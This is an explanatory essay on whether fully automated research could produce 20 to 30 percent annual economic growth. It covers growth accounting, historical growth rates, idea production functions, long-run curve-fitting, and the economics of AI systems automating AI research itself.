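# Economic growth of 20 to 30 percent a year from fully automated research and development

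## What 20 to 30 percent growth a year means

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of what people produce. In the richest countries it has been slow and steady. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that growth in the United States has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, then asks what would happen if machines could perform every task a human can.

Some researchers expect a sharp break with that record. Once AI can do all research and development, they argue, new technology will arrive so quickly that the world economy could grow by 20 or 30 percent a year, doubling about every three years. Others expect AI to raise growth far less, because an economy needs many things besides research, and power stations, clinical trials and building permits would still take time. Jones considers an acceleration "distinctly possible", but only after machines have taken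 over nearly all the tasks essential to production.

### Output and its sources

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Only final goods and services are included so that nothing is counted twice. The price of a loaf of bread, for example, already includes the flour, so the flour is not added separately. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* defines GDP as the sum of the value added at each stage of production, which gives the same total. World product is the same sum for the whole planet. The growth rates in this debate are real, meaning adjusted for inflation. To compare countries, statisticians also convert currencies into international dollars, each of which buys what one US dollar buys in the United States in a base year.

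World product equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, as Davidson (2021) explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. It can double because there are twice as many people, because each person gets twice as many things, or because the things become twice as valuable. World product could therefore grow 25 percent without the world making a quarter more steel, cars and houses. Since world population now grows by less than 1 percent a year, nearly all of that 25 percent would have to come from growth in average income.

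Economists trace output back to its inputs. Capital is the stock of equipment, buildings, vehicles and computers that people have made in order to produce other things. Labour is human work. The standard formula combines them like this:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each combined unit of capital and labour. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input, and in a competitive economy they match the shares of income each input earns. American workers receive about 60 percent of national income (the labour share), so one percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, and one percent more capital raises it by about 0.4 percent.

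Nobody observes A directly. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year when capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent. Capital accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.6, and the remaining 1.2 points are the growth of TFP. Economists usually attribute that remainder to technology, but better courts or better management would raise it too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay sceptical of explosive growth, calls it a "residual catch-all" for this reason.

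Full automation of research and development means that AI, with robots where the work is physical, performs every task in producing new knowledge and designs. A laboratory where AI picks the hypotheses but a technician runs the assays is not fully automated, and neither is a company where AI writes all the code but staff decide what to build next. Fully automating research and development is still narrower than automating the whole economy, since people might still build and run the factories that use the new designs. This difference matters for the growth claim because, according to the review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

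### The arithmetic of compounding

Growth rates are hard to picture because they compound. An economy's output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate as a decimal. The last column of the table shows how long an economy takes to grow 7.2-fold, as it would in a century at 2 percent a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 25 years | Years to match a century at 2 percent |
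|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 67 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 11 | 21 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 95 | 11 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 9.3 | 265 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | 706 | 7.5 |

A century of ordinary growth would take about 11 years at 20 percent a year and seven and a half years at 30 percent. The difference between the two rates compounds, so if two economies started at the same size, after 25 years the one growing at 30 percent would be more than seven times as large as the one growing at 20 percent.

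Davidson illustrates 30 percent growth by imagining past technological changes happening ten times as fast. Factories and homes in Britain and the United States switched to electricity between about 1880 and 1950, a change that would have taken seven years at that speed. The first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk after ten hours of charging. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that progress would have taken four years. (Measured by doubling times, 30 percent growth is closer to nine times as fast as 3 percent, but the illustration still holds.) Some fields, such as fundamental physics, might advance no faster than they do now, provided that other sectors made up the difference.

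The makeup of output would have to change as well as its size. The historian Ian Morris, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, said of an economy 30 times larger than today's that you cannot just "pump it up with a bike pump", because there are not enough of the resources that people now use. Morris had in mind a century of growth at about 3.5 percent a year. At 25 percent a year, the world economy would reach the same size in a little over 15 years, leaving far less time to find substitutes for those resources.

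### Two thousand years of growth

Most long-run figures for the world economy are based on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. The rates below are annual averages from Maddison (2003), *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*.

| Period | World product | World population | World income per head | US income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% | – |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.05% | – |
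| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 0.27% | 0.05% | 0.36% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 0.40% | 0.54% | 1.34% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 0.80% | 1.30% | 1.82% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82% | 0.93% | 0.88% | 1.61% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90% | 1.93% | 2.92% | 2.45% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05% | 1.62% | 1.41% | 1.86% |

An *Economist* article, *Eureka all day long* (2025), summarizes the same history in four growth rates: 0.1 percent a year before 1700, 0.5 percent from 1700 to 1820, 1.9 percent by the end of the 19th century and an average of 2.8 percent in the 20th. For most of those two thousand years, growth meant more people with about the same standard of living. The OECD's *The World Economy* estimates that income per head rose about 50 percent in total between 1000 and 1820, while population grew fourfold.

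The figures in the early rows are unlikely to be accurate to the second decimal place. Maddison says that the documentation before 1820 is weaker and that the estimates involve more conjecture. For the year 1000, the tables put every region of the world between 400 and 450 dollars a head (in 1990 international dollars), which is close to assuming that everyone lived near subsistence. The early growth rates therefore mostly reflect estimates of population. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), an update of the database, adds some detail but keeps the same outline, with pockets of growth in the centuries before 1820 and a general acceleration only afterwards.

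In the fastest quarter-century of growth on record, from 1950 to 1973, world product grew by 4.9 percent a year and doubled in about 14 years. Growth of 25 percent a year would be about five times as fast. Much of the postwar boom took place in countries that were rebuilding or adopting methods already in use elsewhere. In the United States, which had the highest productivity and so had no more productive country to copy, income per head grew by only 2.45 percent a year.

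The American column is the sceptics' best historical evidence. Electricity, antibiotics, the car and the computer all spread through the economy after 1870, and none of them lifted growth per head much above 2 percent for long. People who expect an acceleration point to the world column, where the growth rate has climbed over the very long run, and argue that 150 steady years are too few to rule out another climb. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu, a researcher who has argued that such growth is possible, leaves open whether a jump would be a new mode of growth or a continuation of the old acceleration.

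### The fastest economies so far

Some places have grown at 10 or 20 percent a year, and a few have grown faster. All of them had help that a world economy at the technological frontier would lack. The frontier means the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest income per head.

Japan is the classic case of catch-up growth. Its GDP grew by 9.29 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, according to Maddison's figures. In 1950 the average Japanese income was a fifth of the American one, so Japanese firms could license, imitate and improve on machinery and methods that others had already paid to invent. By 1973 the average Japanese income had reached 69 percent of the American level, and there was much less left to copy. GDP growth then fell to an average of 2.71 percent a year from 1973 to 2001.

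China did the same, starting from further behind and continuing for longer. Its GDP grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, according to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Maddison's estimate for 1973 to 2001 is lower, at 6.72 percent, partly because that period includes several years before the market reforms of 1978. In 2001, after more than two decades of rapid growth, the average Chinese income was still only about 13 percent of the American one, which left plenty of room for further catch-up.

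Official statistics put growth in the Chinese city of Shenzhen at a little over 20 percent a year from 1980, when it became a special economic zone, to 2019, about twice the rate for China as a whole. This is the nearest thing to a sustained precedent for growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, but it does not carry over to the world economy, because Shenzhen drew on inputs from outside and the world as a whole cannot. The city's population rose from roughly 300,000 to more than 13 million. Workers came from the rest of China, and money and factory designs came from Hong Kong and beyond.

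The United States has come close to 20 percent once, during the Second World War. In the national accounts, real GDP rose by about 18 percent in 1941, 19 percent in 1942 and 17 percent in 1943. The Depression had left factories half used and about one worker in seven without a job as late as 1940. War orders brought the factories back into use and the unemployed back to work, and millions of people who had not held jobs before started working. By 1943 unemployment was below 2 percent and the spare capacity was gone. Growth slowed in 1944, and output fell by more than a tenth in 1946 as the orders stopped.

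Small oil states hold the records for economic growth in a single year. Guyana began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019, and its GDP grew by more than 40 percent in 2020 and by about 60 percent in 2022. Equatorial Guinea's output more than doubled in 1997. In both countries, foreign companies brought in existing technology to extract one commodity, and the new revenue was huge relative to the size of the economy. Such growth ends when the wells reach capacity, and the economy can shrink when they decline, as Equatorial Guinea's has in most years since 2013.

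Davidson draws some encouragement from the Chinese case, since 30 percent is only about three times the rate that a very large country sustained for decades. The comparison is fair for construction, migration and social upheaval, because people and institutions evidently can cope with an economy that doubles every seven or eight years. But the examples are little evidence of how quickly new technology can appear, because in each of them most of the technology already existed.

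Poorer countries catching up with richer ones could sustain world growth of 25 percent a year for only a few years. In 2001 average world income was 6,049 dollars, against 27,948 in the United States. Had every country jumped to the American level, world product would have risen 4.6-fold, which is just under seven years of growth at 25 percent. After that, all further growth in income per head would have to come from advancing the economic frontier.

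### Where the figure comes from

The figure of 20 to 30 percent began as a definition. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, described its interest in "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The organisation has said that most people who encountered the term misunderstood it, and nobody could say exactly when it would apply.

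Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst there, quantified it in a 2020 draft report on when such AI might arrive. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Cotra's definition as software that brings about "a tenfold acceleration" in world economic growth. The world economy would more than double within four years of such software appearing. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a conversation with Filan (2021), Cotra described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in two and a half takes 32 percent. Davidson later summarised the definition as "20 to 30 percent", which covers most of that range.

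The definition is also conditional: it describes the acceleration that would follow if everyone used the software wherever it was profitable. People tend to omit this condition when they repeat the definition. AI could therefore meet Cotra's standard while measured growth stayed well below 20 percent, if regulators, unions or habit kept it out of use. The LessWrong post argues instead that growth is the wrong thing to watch, because people could lose the ability to steer events several years before the economy speeds up.

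Davidson's 2021 report defines explosive growth as world product growing by more than 30 percent a year, the threshold most later writers have used. The report examines whether economics gives strong reason to rule out such growth before 2100. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu kept the 30 percent figure in a widely read 2023 paper. Outside this small literature, people use looser numbers. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several: Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year; the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent "and beyond"; and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, of economic "doublings" in the 2030s, which OODA Loop interprets as 100 percent a year. At Amodei's rates, an economy would double every five to seven years, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but would still fall short of both Cotra's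 and Davidson's definitions.

Cotra and Davidson multiplied the present growth rate of about 3 percent by ten to mark a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The resulting figure is therefore less authoritative than its wide use suggests, and it isn't evidence of whether automated research could produce growth that fast.

### One fast year, many fast years, a rising rate

"Growth of 25 percent" can describe three quite different futures. An economy with an output of 100 that grows by 3 percent a year reaches 134 after a decade. If it instead grows by 25 percent for one year and then returns to 3 percent, it reaches 163. A backlog of easy inventions or a recovery from a deep slump might bring a gain that large, but life would go on much as before. If growth stays at 25 percent for all ten years, output reaches 931. If growth starts at 25 percent and the rate itself rises by a tenth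 each year, to 27.5 percent, then about 30 and so on, output reaches roughly 2,800.

Definitions differ on which of these they require. Davidson's 30 percent is an annual rate, which a single exceptional year could in principle exceed. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the advocate of explosive growth requires at least ten times the average rate of the past century, for at least a decade. Cotra, speaking to Filan, expected the economy to double within a couple of years and "keep accelerating from there".

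Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. If output doubles in three years, then in a year and a half, then in nine months, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into six years. On paper, output would therefore be infinite at the end of the sixth year. Economists call such a date a singularity. One curve that Davidson discusses, which fits estimates of world product back to 10,000 BCE, has its singularity in 2047.

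Nobody in the debate expects infinite output, because energy, materials and land would stop growth long before then. A singularity, the point at which a model's output becomes infinite, is a sign that the model is being used outside the range in which it holds. Critics take this as a reason to distrust the models altogether. Davidson replies that a model can be a good guide for several doublings before it breaks down, and that in some models growth speeds up without limit but output never becomes infinite.

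## How research produces growth, and how much 25 percent would take

The growth models in this debate depend on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves all of it for everyone else. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this with computers and software. A firm that wants to give a million workers a computer has to buy a million computers, but once a programmer has written a spreadsheet program, all million workers can use it at the same time.

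A company that wants to make twice as many cars can build a second factory with the same machines and number of workers, using the design it already has. Doubling the capital and labour is enough to double output, so if engineers also improve the design, output more than doubles. Paul Romer put this observation at the centre of growth theory in 1990 and later won a Nobel prize for the work. It follows that average income depends on the total number of ideas in the world, but on the number of machines per worker. More researchers can therefore make everybody richer, even in a growing population.

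### The idea production function

Economists describe the step from research to technology with the idea production function:

growth of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is total factor productivity, which here stands for the stock of useful ideas. The left side is its yearly percentage growth.
- R is effective research input.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 41 percent more, because teams duplicate each other's work.
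- β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 3, then once A has doubled, the same research staff produces one eighth of the growth it did before.

Some papers write the equation with φ (phi) in place of β, where φ = 1 − β.

Now suppose that technology grows at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research input, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel out only if

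growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. If this ratio is 0.5, research input growing at 4 percent a year sustains TFP growth of 2 percent a year.

Jones derived this result in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to correct Romer's model and others like it, which in effect set β at zero. In those models, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing forever, and doubling their number permanently raises the growth rate. But industrial countries had enormously expanded their research staffs without any such rise. If β is above zero, steady growth requires an ever larger research effort, which only a growing population can supply in the long run.

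A single increase in research still raises growth, but the extra growth fades. For example, a larger research budget might lift TFP growth from 1 percent to 2 percent. Charles Jones calculates that half of that gain would be gone after 14 years if β is 3, or after two centuries if β is 0.2.

### How much research has had to grow

The best-known attempt to measure β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). It measures research output as American TFP growth, averaged over each decade. It measures research input as national spending on research, software and other intellectual property, divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of skilled people the money could hire, so a pay rise for scientists does not count as more research.

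Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research input rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell somewhat. The growth obtained per unit of research therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. Over the same period, A grew by about 1.5 percent a year, and dividing 5 by 1.5 gives a β of a little over 3. The estimate is 3.4 in the working paper and about 3.1 in the version that Bloom and colleagues (2020) published in the *American Economic Review*. If λ is 1, a β of 3.1 implies returns to research of 0.32.

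Totals for a whole economy can mislead if they rise only because there are more products to work on, while research on each product stays as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise for individual technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, though chips still have far higher returns than the economy as a whole. For corn yields, β was 4.5 or 7.2, depending on which research they counted. Most of the listed companies they could follow for two decades or more also got less growth from each unit of research. There were exceptions, such as cotton research, which became more productive by one of the two measures.

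With returns of 0.32, research input growing at 4.3 percent a year sustains TFP growth of 1.4 percent. Output grows faster than that, because people invest part of the extra output in machines and buildings, which raise output again. If capital grows at the same rate as output and labour earns 60 percent of income, then

growth of output = growth of A ÷ 0.6 + growth of the workforce

TFP growth of 1.4 percent thus raises output per worker by 2.3 percent a year. With a workforce growing by 1 percent, the economy grows by 3.3 percent, close to the American growth rate since World War II. The match shows that the model can produce slow, steady growth from a rapidly expanding research effort, but it doesn't independently confirm the model, because Bloom and colleagues worked out β from much the same data.

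Much of that expansion cannot go on indefinitely. American income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since 1950. Charles Jones attributes 0.7 percentage points of that to the rising share of people who do research, 0.5 to more schooling, 0.3 to better use of people's talents, 0.2 to a higher share of people in work and only 0.3 to population growth. The share of people who do research and years of schooling both have limits, so these figures suggest that growth will slow without AI.

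The estimate of 0.32 is uncertain because nobody knows how much of the work of founding a company counts as research, or how much American growth comes from laboratories in Germany, Japan and China. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* reports an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu of about 0.6. They argue that the average ability of researchers fell as research drew in a larger share of the population, so counting researchers overstates how much research effort grew. AI would avoid this decline in ability, since its operators could run many copies of the best model.

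Another dispute is over why research yields less than it did. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell, rather than harder to find. If so, extra inventors, human or artificial, would add less than the equation implies while the obstacles to selling remained.

### Working back from 25 percent

The same two formulas, worked backward, give the growth in research input needed for output to grow by 25 percent a year. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, output per worker has to grow by 24 percent. Multiplying that by 0.6 gives the required TFP growth, 14.4 percent, and dividing the result by 0.32 gives the required growth in research input, 45 percent a year.

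| Growth of output | Growth of TFP | Growth of research input |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (roughly the American record) | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 11% | 36% |
| 25% | 14% | 45% |
| 30% | 17% | 54% |

The formulas treat growth as continuous. With yearly compounding, the last three figures become 38, 49 and 61 percent. Ten years of 25 percent growth would then take a 54-fold increase in research input, more than twice the increase that Bloom and colleagues found over about seventy years.

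The human research workforce could not grow fast enough. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. If that number grew by 45 percent a year, it would exceed the present population of the world in about 16 years. Computing capacity can grow much faster. According to *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, the capacity of the world's Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, which is roughly 130 percent a year. If AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. Continued growth in computing at that rate would then increase research input fast enough, provided that computing could substitute for everything else research needs.

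The required growth in research input depends heavily on the returns to research. It falls from 45 percent a year to 24 percent with Ekerdt and Wu's figure of 0.6 for those returns. These rates assume that capital, such as factories, machines and power stations, also grows by 25 percent a year. If capital grew by only 10 percent a year, TFP would have to grow by about 20 percent and research input by 64 percent.

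A one-time jump in research input would raise growth only temporarily. If λ is again 1 and research input rises tenfold overnight, then stays constant, TFP growth jumps from 1.4 percent to 14 percent, but the easier discoveries soon run out and the rate halves within about two and a half years. Planned Obsolescence guesses that very advanced AI would increase the world's innovative effort more than 100-fold. With returns of 0.32, a single 100-fold increase would eventually make output per worker about 12 times as large, equivalent to 11 years of growth at 25 percent. Sustaining that growth for longer would require research effort to keep expanding.

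These calculations take a relationship that economists have observed only while research grew by about 4 percent a year and apply it to rates ten times as high. Economists can also estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data, and a ratio of one third could come from two large numbers or two tiny ones. If both are close to zero, adding researchers barely speeds up discovery, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. Some growth theories assume something close to this. In their extreme form, technology has a maximum speed of advance, and adding AI researchers would only bring the economy up to that speed. The historical record offers little evidence to settle the matter, because nobody has ever multiplied a country's research staff by ten in a year.

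### More people, more ideas

Economic growth has sped up greatly once in history, from almost zero to 3 percent a year, and the idea production function offers an explanation. For most of the past, better technology, such as new crops and tools, led to a larger population, which used up the gain. Galor and Weil (1998), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, call this the Malthusian regime, after the economist Thomas Malthus.

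*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combined the Malthusian assumption with the nonrivalry of ideas. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use what each of them invents, so technology improves faster, which makes the population grow faster. The model implies that a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, and estimates for most of the past million years fit that pattern. Kremer also compared societies that rising seas had cut off from one another, including those of Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The ones that began with more people went on to have faster technical progress and population growth.

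How strong this feedback is depends on how many more people each improvement supports. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in A eventually supports ε (epsilon) percent more people, and that research input rises in proportion to population. The idea production function then becomes

growth of A ∝ A^(ελ − β)

Growth speeds up if and only if ελ is greater than β. If land is fixed and accounts for a third of the value of output, for example, the population must grow by 3 percent to cancel out the gain from 1 percent better technology, so ε is 3. Growth then accelerates if the returns to research, λ/β, are above one third. The modern American estimate is 0.32, just below that, so if these numbers are about right, the returns must have been a little higher in the past for growth to have accelerated.

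In the late nineteenth century, people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer meant more people. Davidson dates the change to about 1880 and argues that it explains why growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Technology continued to advance at a steady pace because the number of researchers kept rising.

Davidson argues that AI could cause explosive growth by restoring the link. More ideas would bring more output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson assumes that AI can replace people in ordinary production as well as in research.

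In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, illustrates this kind of feedback with an imaginary economy. It has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units of each input, taking each from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed the same, output would only have doubled in each generation.

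### Extending the curve

A curve that fits past growth may not predict when the next acceleration will come. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and jokingly dated infinite population to Friday 13 November 2026. Population did not follow the curve for long. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

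Output has slowed less than population. The economist Robin Hanson studied its long-run growth in 2000, and Roodman later fitted a more elaborate model to estimates of world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In Roodman's model, the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, and random shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. The model's median date for a singularity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the same model gives even odds of 30 percent growth by 2043. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) still has a median of 2047, and contrasts it with the more common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

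Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each new figure from the ones before it. Its predictions for the industrial revolution were too low. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was in each case higher than in at least nine out of ten simulated histories. Since 1990 its predictions have been too high, with growth slower and steadier than the model implies. The recent errors weaken a forecast for 2047 more than the earlier ones do, because they come from the period that is closest to 2047 and has the best data.

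The oldest figures are guesswork by comparison. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by an income of $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Roodman argues that the population estimates draw on real evidence, such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome. Still, a smooth curve through a few uncertain points cannot rule out long periods of stagnation broken by sudden jumps.

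The curve is also in tension with Davidson's account of the past 150 years. If falling birth rates ended the old feedback around 1880, then steady growth since then is not evidence against the theory. But in that case, a curve fitted to data from both before and after the break cannot predict when a new feedback will begin. That depends on when AI becomes good enough, and ancient population data don't help us estimate that date.

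Davidson gives more weight to the recent record when forecasting the near future and to the longer record when forecasting the distant future, and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Davidson also considers stagnation plausible, since the number of researchers may stop growing. Economists in the most thorough survey Davidson could find expected growth much closer to today's rate. Their average forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and all of them put at least a 90 percent chance on the rate staying below 5 percent. However, the survey did not mention AI and showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century.

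Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, found even this cautious conclusion too bold. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he agrees that growth accelerated. If incomes had always grown as fast as they have since 1870, people a few centuries earlier would have been too poor to survive. But Jones objects to the inference that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 percent to 3, it could rise tenfold again. If the starting rate was 0.03 percent, growth rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase is infinite. The past is secure evidence only of a gain of about 3 percentage points, which is a poor precedent for the further 27 points needed to reach 30 percent.

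Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used this argument to dismiss growth of 3 percent, and would have been wrong. Davidson proposed counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of world product, so that the ratio would not depend on an arbitrary starting point. This avoids the infinite ratio, but it still relies on the ancient estimates, and one unexpected acceleration does not make another likely. Davidson accepted this, and claimed only that the tenfold comparison is a reason to examine the mechanism before ruling out the outcome.

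They disagreed less about how long such growth might last. Benjamin Jones calculated that a century of growth at 30 percent a year would multiply income about 250 billion times, and called sustained growth at that rate very extreme. A limited burst, "like a decade", seemed more plausible to him. Davidson agreed that the case is weaker for longer periods, at least for goods and services that people consume. He suggested that growth might stay that fast for longer if consumption by AIs and robots also counted.

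## AI that automates AI research

AI companies will probably automate their own research before anyone automates medicine or engineering. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and much of it has a clear measure of success, such as a test score. A company whose AI speeds up its research gains a lead over its competitors. AI companies also have more data and expertise in their own industry than in any other.

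Automating this research could create a feedback loop. AI software consists of the algorithms, training data and code that turn computing hardware into a working AI system. Better software lets a company train an equally good system with fewer operations, or run more copies of it on the same chips. If the copies do AI research, the company has more researchers to improve the software further. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can use better software almost immediately, so Chan and colleagues focus on a loop that improves only software, with a fixed stock of chips. They would call it an intelligence explosion if it compressed years of progress into months or less.

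### When the loop speeds up

The idea production function also describes this loop, with the quality of AI software, S, in place of A:

growth of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

If a fixed team of people does all the research, R is constant. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(−β), so it falls toward zero as S rises if β is above zero, just as TFP growth does with a fixed research staff.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the quality of the software doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. R then rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

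growth of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if the returns to software research, λ/β, are above 1, stays exponential if they equal 1 and slows if they are below 1. With β at 1 and λ at 1.4, each doubling of S takes 24 percent less time than the one before. With λ at 0.7, each doubling takes 23 percent longer, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The condition for progress to speed up is the same as in the Malthusian economy, with ε equal to 1.

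The assumption that R rises in proportion to S is easiest to defend when software needs less compute to run, since the same chips can then run more copies. It is harder to say how many extra researchers a smarter system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality in this case too, but call it questionable. The assumption may be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one brilliant one.

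### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period of fairly steady progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does this with round numbers. Algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, which means software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The staff of the leading laboratories and the compute available for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. Equal growth rates imply returns of 1, which is the borderline.

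Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho reached a similar figure in 2024 from areas such as chess engines and computer vision. Ho and Parker Whitfill later studied three subfields of AI research, measuring research effort by the number of different authors who published in each. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of returns run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. The 90 percent ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the third excludes returns below 1.

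All these figures are far above the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the American economy, but they may be too high. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so the estimates may attribute to researchers progress that came from more chips. Counting authors can also skew the estimates in either direction, because people in neighbouring fields contribute ideas without appearing in the count. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the estimated returns.

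Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could accelerate if the central estimates held. They use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, a figure from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025). On these assumptions, each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months.

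This result is sensitive to the inputs. A λ of 1.4 means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times the progress, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.7 and the returns are unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months. If efficiency also triples each year at the start, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, rather than growing about sixfold, the speed-up takes four and a half years. Both calculations include only one limit, the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

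### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training trial models, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher has half as much compute. Under one rule of thumb, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 46 percent.

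More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. But this doesn't help if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, because better software lets companies train larger models too. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-only explosion would then be impossible. They also point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might extend those predictions. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for compute, but their results were inconclusive.

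Some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large models. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, saves a lot of compute at large scale and relatively little at small scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in the main stage of training has raised compute efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold for small models. Progress could therefore slow if companies stopped adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that companies looked for algorithms that would use more compute because they expected to have more each year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different algorithms.

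### Working in parallel

When a company doubles its research staff, two teams can end up making the same discovery. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, focuses on the limit to how much research people or AIs can usefully do at the same time. The usual equation for research progress has no such limit, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in ten minutes. But engineers at a robot factory have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it, and hiring more engineers does not remove those steps.

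AI research has similar delays. Parts of a training run must be done in sequence because each step needs the result of the last, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can take three months or more. A million AI researchers would also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and avoid all pursuing the same idea. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology" and argues that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the tools or the researchers.

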